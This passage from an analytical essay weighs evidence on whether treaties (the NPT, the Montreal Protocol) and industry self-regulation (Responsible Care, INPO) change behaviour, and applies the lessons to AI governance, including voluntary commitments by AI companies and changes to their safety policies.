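Supporters also cite the record of the treaty's members. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, South Africa joined after dismantling its bombs, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. A treaty with no effect could have the same record if the states that want weapons stay out or leave.

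Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by comparing members and non-members year by year, adjusting for factors such as rivalries and access to nuclear technology. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu collected 13 such studies. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

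In a 2016 study, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for what governments wanted before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They inferred this from the other treaties each government had accepted. Even after this correction, states that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

The correction is clever because it uses behaviour to measure something that von Stein had to treat as unobservable. But a government's enthusiasm for treaties in general may reveal little about its private interest in a bomb. Iraq and Libya both ratified the treaty and then worked on nuclear weapons in secret.

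Even a perfect correction would leave two other problems. First, very few countries have pursued nuclear weapons and nearly all countries have now joined the treaty, so the estimate depends on a small number of cases. Second, a country's behaviour may depend on whether other countries have joined. Fuhrmann and Lupu argue that the treaty works partly by reducing uncertainty about what others are doing. If a non-member drops its plans because a rival has joined, a comparison of members with non-members will understate the treaty's effect. The CSIS article's subtitle raises the possibility that the question is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that statistics of this kind could never settle it.

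However, self-selection doesn't explain everything. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, points out that giving up nuclear weapons by law is risky for every state, because nobody can predict its security needs decades ahead. A government that had no use for a bomb in 1970 might badly want one in 2000, when it would be bound by a legal promise and subject to inspections. Some members also joined under pressure. After India's nuclear test, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology from countries that had not ratified. This makes self-selection less of a worry, but the pressure, rather than the treaty, may have kept those countries from building weapons.

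### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the poor record of economic sanctions against nuclear programmes is misleading. When a threat of sanctions works, the government never starts a programme and nobody imposes sanctions, so the record includes only cases in which the threat has already failed.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 12 governments would start a nuclear programme if nothing stood in their way. A credible threat of sanctions deters eight. The other four, the most determined, go ahead and suffer sanctions, and one of them gives up. A historian who lists the sanctions finds one success in four, although the policy stopped nine of the 12 governments.

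States already willing to comply with a treaty are more likely to join it, which makes treaties look more effective than they are. The bias is reversed for punishment, which looks less effective than it is because only states that resist changing their behaviour are punished.

An argument from hidden successes is easy to abuse, since anybody can claim that a threat deterred countries that were never interested. Miller's version is more credible because it makes predictions that could fail. If American threats deterred countries, nuclear programmes should have become rarer after the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law and, by Miller's dating, the threats became credible. The decline should also have been concentrated among countries that depended on the United States. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), finds that dependent states did become less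 likely to pursue the bomb after that date, while the sanctions actually imposed mostly failed.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University writes that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. South Korea and Taiwan started programmes but later stopped, even though both were under serious military threat. Julia MacDonald, one of the scholars who reviewed Miller's later book for ISSF, an online forum on international security, found his emphasis on American sanctions convincing.

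One rival explanation is that countries that depended on the United States often had its protection too, and so had less need for a bomb. But that protection was older than the sanctions laws, so it can't easily explain why the change came in the late 1970s. The effect of joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to separate from that of the sanctions, because membership was growing in the same years and the treaty's inspections helped the United States identify which countries to threaten. To some extent, Miller and the treaty's supporters are giving different explanations for why the same few programmes never began.

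### How much the Montreal Protocol changed

People who think treaties can work often cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* calls it a notable exception among environmental treaties and credits it with phasing out 98% of those chemicals.

The 98% is the whole change in the chemicals, so to find the treaty's effect we would have to subtract the cuts that governments and companies would have made without it. Early research cited by Downs and colleagues suggested that these were large. In 1994, Scott Barrett argued that the protocol might not have improved much on what countries would have done separately. The same year, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that it "codified reductions in CFC emissions that polluters were voluntarily prepared to accomplish". CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were the main chemicals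 the protocol covered. Downs and colleagues add that most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification.

These findings fit Sunstein's argument that the cuts were in America's own interest. But the early cuts are ambiguous in the same way as the Article VIII evidence. Companies may have made them because they were going to anyway, or because they expected a treaty.

The 1994 studies also provide no evidence about the later years. Governments tightened the protocol several times, turning its original partial cuts into a complete phase-out. They set up a fund to help poorer countries comply and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. A country that would have halved its use on its own might not have stopped entirely, and one with no plans to cut might have joined for the funding or the trade. The treaty probably did more to complete the phase-out and extend it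 to reluctant countries than to start the cuts.

### An average across treaties

The largest attempt to measure what treaties achieve is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, which Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in 2022. According to Hoffman's description of the work for Democracy Without Borders, his team searched 11 databases over ten years, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. It then pooled the results of the 82 better-designed studies.

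Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights and other subjects mostly did not, and some may have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the example of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the study links to a rise in child labour.

That example calls for caution, because if the countries with the worst problems are the keenest to sign, an imperfect correction for self-selection will make a treaty look harmful. A study can also miss a real benefit, since "no significant effect" often means that there was too little data to tell. Simmons and Hopkins estimated an effect of 17.7 points in the year of signing, which would matter a great deal if it were real, but their confidence interval just included zero.

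The sample is also narrower than *Lessons for COP30* suggests in describing the research as an analysis of 250,000 agreements. That is roughly how many treaties exist, and even if each of the 224 studies had covered a different one, they would have covered fewer than one in a thousand. Researchers tend to evaluate treaties whose results appear in annual statistics, and trade treaties fit that description much better than treaties meant to prevent war. The dispute over Article VIII concerned a finance treaty, so effects can be hard to establish even in the field with the best results.

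Hoffman and colleagues also looked for features that made treaties work better. Enforcement was the only one under negotiators' control that showed promise outside trade and finance. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman recommend that policymakers consider enforcement for environmental and other treaties. The team had announced in the review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that it would compare treaties by enforcement, so the finding is less likely to be a chance result picked out afterwards from many comparisons.

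But negotiators don't add enforcement to treaties at random. States that expect to comply have less reason to fear penalties, which could make enforcement look more effective than it is. States also insist on penalties, as they do on inspections, where cheating is most tempting, and this could have the opposite effect. The finding does agree with what Downs and colleagues predicted from theory 26 years earlier, which is a better reason to believe it than the pooled numbers alone.

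### Applying the averages to AI

A treaty that limited the most powerful AI systems would require a few countries to change their behaviour a great deal and the rest hardly at all. Suppose that 150 states sign a ban on training models above a certain size, and only three of them have companies able to do it. If all three cheat, 98% of the members are still complying. Judging the treaty's effect requires knowing how many of the countries with such companies joined, and what they would have done otherwise.

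Even a real average effect might be too small for AI governance. Simmons estimated that accepting Article VIII reduced the chance of restrictions from 87% to 69%. That reduction is useful for trade, where each country that stays open helps a little. But if one forbidden training run could cause a catastrophe, a treaty that left a 69% chance of such a run would be close to useless.

The success of trade and finance treaties is also a doubtful guide to AI governance. A government that blocks payments abroad soon faces complaints from importers and investors, who lose money and can go elsewhere, but one that secretly lets its companies train a forbidden model might attract investors. Markets punish violations in finance, whereas somebody would have to punish violations of an AI treaty, and the tariff illustration suggests that no available punishment may be enough if the treaty is deep enough.

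Screening could still be valuable. If joining an AI treaty meant opening data centres to inspectors before receiving any benefits, rivals would learn something about a government's plans from its willingness to join. Rivals who each fear that the other is racing ahead might need that information. They would learn very little from a treaty that any government can join just by signing.

Miller's research supports a different approach, in which the countries that supply advanced chips threaten to cut off anyone who starts a dangerous project. If the threat worked, suppliers would rarely have to carry it out and the record might show no successes, so critics should count the projects that dependent countries never began. But American threats worked on countries that relied on the United States, so they are poor evidence that chip suppliers could restrain a rival able to make its own chips.

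## Measured results of industry self-regulation

Private companies build most of the AI systems that a treaty might limit, and companies in other industries have often regulated themselves, setting and enforcing their own rules wholly or mainly without the state. In *Social Media Companies Should Self-Regulate. Now*, the business scholars Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021) urged technology companies to form a coalition before governments acted. They had studied television, films and video games, among other industries, and concluded that effective self-regulation benefits both firms and the public and makes governments less likely to step in. AI companies made a similar move in July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety practices for the most capable models.

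*Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (2021), a longer article by the same scholars, adds radio advertising and computerised airline reservation systems, and describes all of its older examples as attempts. Other writers list more successes. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) mentions a commodity futures exchange, international shipping, nuclear power and communities that have shared fisheries for centuries. In some New England harbours, lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who take too much. Medieval fairs threw out traders who broke their agreements.

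These last two examples worked because members could punish anyone who cheated. Modern companies mostly can't, since they may not destroy a rival's property, and competition law stops them from jointly boycotting a rival or raising its prices. A trade association can expel a member, but the member can also just leave.

The lists also count a scheme as a success whether it held off regulation or reduced harm. A scheme could easily do the first, which benefits the industry, without the second, which benefits everyone else. To know whether a scheme reduced harm, we need data on that harm from firms inside and outside it. Few industries have such data, but American chemical manufacturers do.

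### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the whole chemical industry because most people did not distinguish one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In response, the main American trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership, as King and Lenox describe in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

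Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified what procedures firms should have but set no limits on emissions. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no target. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. A board member described the approach as gentle, with no coercion behind it.

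The association tightened its oversight later. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, reports that in 1996 it set a deadline, the end of 1999, for members to adopt every practice, and began giving the names of laggards to a committee of its board. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show the ranking to the membership. Some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure, though the association maintained that it had never expelled anyone. (Such resignations can make the remaining members look better on average even if none of them has changed.)

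### Comparing members with non-members

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The number of firms in Responsible Care grew from 130 to 160 after 1990.

They weighted each chemical by how small a spill the law requires a company to report. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. Then, for each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally release:

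relative emissions = actual releases − releases expected for that size and line of business

A plant with a positive score is dirtier than its peers. The scores let King and Lenox ask who joined and whether joining helped.

The firms that joined tended to be large and well known, as we'd expect of companies with a reputation to protect. They also tended to be dirtier than their peers and to work in dirtier parts of the industry. King and Lenox suggest that firms with poor records valued membership more because, after an accident, a member could say that it had followed accepted practice. The usual worry about treaties is the opposite, that well-behaved states are the ones that join.

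Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years, so an advocate could truthfully report a big improvement during Responsible Care. But after 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. From 1990 onwards, members also improved more slowly than non-members of similar size, visibility and past performance.

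King and Lenox then compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left. The difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant, partly because so few firms changed status. They therefore put more weight on the absence of any benefit than on the suggestion of harm. They also noted that the programme might look worse than it was if members reported their releases more fully than other firms did, or if Responsible Care turned activists' attention to non-members and so pushed them to clean up.

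*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) went further in correcting for self-selection in its study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. The correction relies on the fact that whole companies join Responsible Care, even though pollution comes from individual plants. For example, if Dow Chemical had a plant in New Jersey under strong local pressure to clean up, meeting the programme's standards would cost Dow less. Dow would then be more likely to join, which would enrol its Louisiana plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If Responsible Care works, plants enrolled this way should pollute less than similar plants outside the programme.

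On average, membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside it, while pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year.

The method assumes that what happens in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana only through Dow's membership in Responsible Care. If Dow carried cleaner methods from one plant to the other, the programme would look better than it was, so that can't explain the unfavourable result. But if Dow moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the added pollution there to the programme. The size of the estimate is also unstable. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat smaller sample and found no average effect on pollution for a plant of given size. It found increases of 7–9% in air pollution only under some assumptions.

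That draft also reports that between 1990 and 2000 members' air pollution, adjusted for plant size and toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year, while non-members' fell by only 2.6%. This may be partly because members started out dirtier. King and Lenox found that poor performers generally improve faster, whether or not they join anything, because they have easier cuts left to make and because a bad year often results from a one-off accident. Depending on the comparison, membership in the same industry over much the same years appears to have had a large benefit, no benefit or a harmful effect. We can safely conclude only that the two most careful comparisons both fail to find that membership reduced pollution.

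However, the programme's codes also cover plant safety, and membership seems to have made accidents less likely between 1988 and 2001. One estimate, which uses regulators' pressure over pollution to predict which firms joined, is that membership reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members also finds a reduction, but of only 0.66. The larger estimate assumes that pressure over pollution doesn't affect accidents directly. That is doubtful, since a firm that replaces old equipment to cut its emissions may also make the plant safer.

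Perhaps companies behave better when they bear more of the harm themselves. An explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and makes the news, whereas a steady leak of toxic chemicals mostly harms the neighbours. Responsible Care's record is more mixed than critics of self-regulation often assume, and anyone who cites only the pollution studies is also choosing evidence by its outcome.

### Expulsion and outside certification

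If a scheme attracts bad firms because membership demands little of them, stricter enforcement should keep them away. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes across a sample of more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. According to Lenox, the programmes that did not attract polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules.

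Lenox offers this explanation as speculation, which seems right with only four programmes. The textile industry's code, for example, was optional for members of its association, and about a third adopted it, many to please clothing brands that had codes of their own. Firms that joined for that reason would probably be cleaner than firms that joined to hide a poor record, regardless of any expulsions. Attracting clean firms is also different from making dirty ones cleaner, since a scheme with strict entry rules can have excellent members without improving any of them.

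Responsible Care introduced outside checks later. From the mid-1990s, members could volunteer for a review, but the review covered only whether a company had a system for managing problems such as transport accidents, not whether the system worked. In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to pass an audit.

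Andrew King and Lenox's research may have helped bring about the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits their work with a direct role. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's defenders answer the same research by pointing to reforms (the new management system and security programme) and to praise for Responsible Care at that year's UN summit in Johannesburg. The praise shows how a scheme comes to be thought of as a model, but it is not a measure of emissions.

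Certification gave researchers a good opportunity, because it changed the rules for members on a known date and left everyone else alone. They could compare the change among members with the change among non-members over the same years:

effect of certification = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed all chemical plants equally, such as a recession. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) applied this method to emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applied it to accidents. Neither found a statistically discernible effect.

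| Study | Plants | Years | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–96 | Did members cut pollution faster? | No, and possibly more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | Did membership change pollution? | 15.9% more than similar plants |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 | 1996–2010 | Did certification cut emissions? | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | Did certification cut accidents? | No discernible effect |

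This result casts some doubt on the usual advice to keep the voluntary scheme and add independent auditors. But it may only show that these auditors checked the wrong thing, since they certified management systems and did not set emissions limits. Firms may also have started to improve in 2002, when they learned the auditors were coming, and a comparison that dates the new regime from 2005 would miss some of that improvement.

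Certification may have had little left to add, because most of Responsible Care's code was already compulsory by the time outsiders were checking whether members followed it. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early version of the emissions study, reports that laws and regulations covered 13% of the program's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

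Responsible Care did help the chemical industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how an accident at one chemical firm harmed others. The harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after Responsible Care began. Fading memories of Bhopal might explain some of the decline, but Barnett and King also found signs that an accident at a member firm did less damage to the rest of the industry. If that is right, the programme delivered what its founders wanted most. King and Lenox had seen the danger that an industry could protect its shared reputation just by changing what people think, whereas fishermen can protect a shared fishery only by leaving fish in the water.

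### Why nuclear operators are the usual success story

The favourite counterexample is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO inspects and grades its members' reactors. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote a book about it in 1994, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

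Rees may well be right, but nobody can check his judgement the way King and Lenox checked Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nearly all the firms in concentrated industries tend to adopt such schemes at the same time, which makes the schemes' effects hard to identify. Every American utility with a reactor joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. Comparing safety before and after INPO's founding doesn't isolate its effect either, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, tightened its own rules after the same accident, and either body could have made the industry safer by 1990. INPO's reputation as the best case of self-regulation therefore rests on much weaker measurement than Responsible Care's reputation as a disappointing one.

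People have proposed several reasons for INPO's success. One is shared reputation. Its founding chairman recalled realising that an accident at any plant would affect every plant, and that each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee". Another is peer pressure among chief executives, who hear one another's grades. A third is insurance, because the industry's insurer considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums. A fourth is the threat of intervention by the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

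| Proposed cause | Responsible Care before certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure from fellow executives | Yes | Yes |
| Inspections by people from outside the company | Optional, and only of management systems | Regular |
| Insurance tied to the scheme's grades | No | Yes |
| A regulator that acts on the scheme's findings | No | Yes |
| Number of firms | 130 to 160, out of about 1,500 | A few dozen |
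| Competition on price | Normal | Limited by regulation |

Chemical companies also shared a reputation, and their executives also pressured one another, but their pollution fell no faster as a result. So those two causes aren't enough by themselves, at least for pollution. The other five rows all differ at once, and any one of them, or some combination, might explain the result. To find out which, a researcher would need to compare more schemes, such as one with inspectors and no regulator, or one with a regulator and a hundred competing firms.

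Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its managers had resisted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company's board bluntly that its managers were failing, and the top executives soon left. This sequence suggests that peer pressure was not enough on its own. But the NRC might have reopened the plant under the same managers, so INPO probably added something that the regulator could not. One plant is not enough to show how much each usually contributes, and cases where peer pressure worked without a shutdown are less likely to have been written about.

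King and Lenox cautiously conclude that a scheme may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry but know what is going on inside it. They offer this as a hypothesis because they studied only one scheme, although their data covered thousands of plants. On this reading, INPO is hardly a precedent for self-regulation without the state. It supports an arrangement in which an industry body does much of the inspecting and a regulator that can close a plant awaits the results.

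### The schemes that drop off the lists

Anyone who looks for models of self-regulation today will find the ones that still exist, which creates survivorship bias. Schemes that collapse stop publishing annual reports, and schemes that a government takes over become part of the history of government regulation.

Two of the industries that Cusumano and colleagues studied were American broadcasting and airline reservations. Broadcasters had a voluntary code for decades that limited how much advertising a station could carry. They abandoned it in the early 1980s, after the Justice Department sued over those limits as a restraint on competition. Airlines that owned reservation systems listed their own flights first until federal rules banned the practice in 1984. A reader who knows only about film and video game ratings, which are still in use, will think better of self-regulation than one who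 knows all four cases.

Counting only the codes that survive can overstate how often self-regulation works. Suppose that 20 industries each adopt a code. Five codes reduce harm and survive, four do nothing but survive because they please the public, five collapse, and six fail and are replaced by laws. A survey of the surviving codes would find that five out of nine work (56%), when only five out of the original 20 do (25%). The bias could also run the other way if a code worked so well that a government copied it into law and the voluntary version disappeared from the list. This may have partly happened to Responsible Care. Laws covered three quarters of its activities by 2002, although nobody has shown that lawmakers were copying it.

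According to Nash, only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had environmental codes. They were mostly in industries that the public already distrusted, such as chemicals, oil and forestry. The oil industry launched its code the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Drug companies had no plans for a code, although their products also cause accidental deaths, and Nash suggests that this was because the public already thought well enough of them. The record therefore comes mostly from industries in trouble, and it is weak evidence of how often an industry restrains itself before a disaster, which is what people want from AI companies.

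Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to widen the sample. In 2023 he publicly offered to pay for case studies of standards meant to protect the public, as a guide to what AI standards might look like, and he later published the results. He included standards that governments had imposed, so a voluntary scheme that later became law could still be counted, which avoids one kind of survivorship bias. But he and the writers who responded chose cases they thought worth studying rather than drawing them from a full list of industries, and a standard generally had to exist before anyone would propose writing about it. The collection is useful for learning how standards are written and enforced, but not for estimating how often they appear when an industry needs them or what share of them work.

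### How far AI companies resemble nuclear operators

AI companies meet one of INPO's conditions fairly well, since only a handful can train the most capable models. They may also share a reputation, because a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all. But INPO's members had little to gain by undercutting one another, because regulation limited competition between them. AI companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and a delay of a few months can do a company serious harm. They have also lacked a regulator with the NRC's powers. And no public database records the harm or near misses at each AI company the way the EPA's reports record releases from each chemical plant, so outsiders struggle to stay informed.

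The AI industry's best documented promises date from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

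In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used companies' disclosures to score all 16 that had made the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on this measure.

A zero means that a company had published no evidence of keeping the promise, so some companies that scored zero may have had good security without disclosing it. Publishing a detailed description of their defences would help a thief, but that is no reason to stop an independent auditor from inspecting them and reporting the result. The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed, because Wang and colleagues studied only companies that signed, and some of the promises may have been easy to keep. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts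 test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do that sort of testing.

The companies' safety policies are a harder test, because in them the companies stated what they would do when safety hurt their business. Two of these policies have since become looser. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, complained that the new version also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which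 are models given extra training for a particular purpose, and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes.

Anthropic made the bigger change. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a much weaker one, to consider a delay mainly if it was ahead of its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. Anthropic also said that the science of measuring dangerous abilities was less clear-cut than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to act.

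Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the promised reports but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Supporters of the change can reasonably answer that a threshold nobody knows how to measure never gave much warning, but an uncertain measurement could equally be a reason to stop earlier.

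The companies' main reason deserves to be taken seriously, because economists have given it for decades. A firm that holds back alone bears the whole expense and loses customers to its rivals. But this is also the standard explanation of why voluntary schemes fail without enforcement, so a company that offers it concedes much of the critics' case. It especially weakens the hope that self-regulation will keep regulators away, because a company that can keep its promise only if its rivals have to do the same needs someone with the power to make them.

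AI companies have been more transparent than the chemical firms of the 1990s, whose grades stayed private. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their policies, so critics could compare the old text with the new within days. Government regulation is also beginning. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, and each company writes its own framework, much as Responsible Care's members set their own pollution targets.
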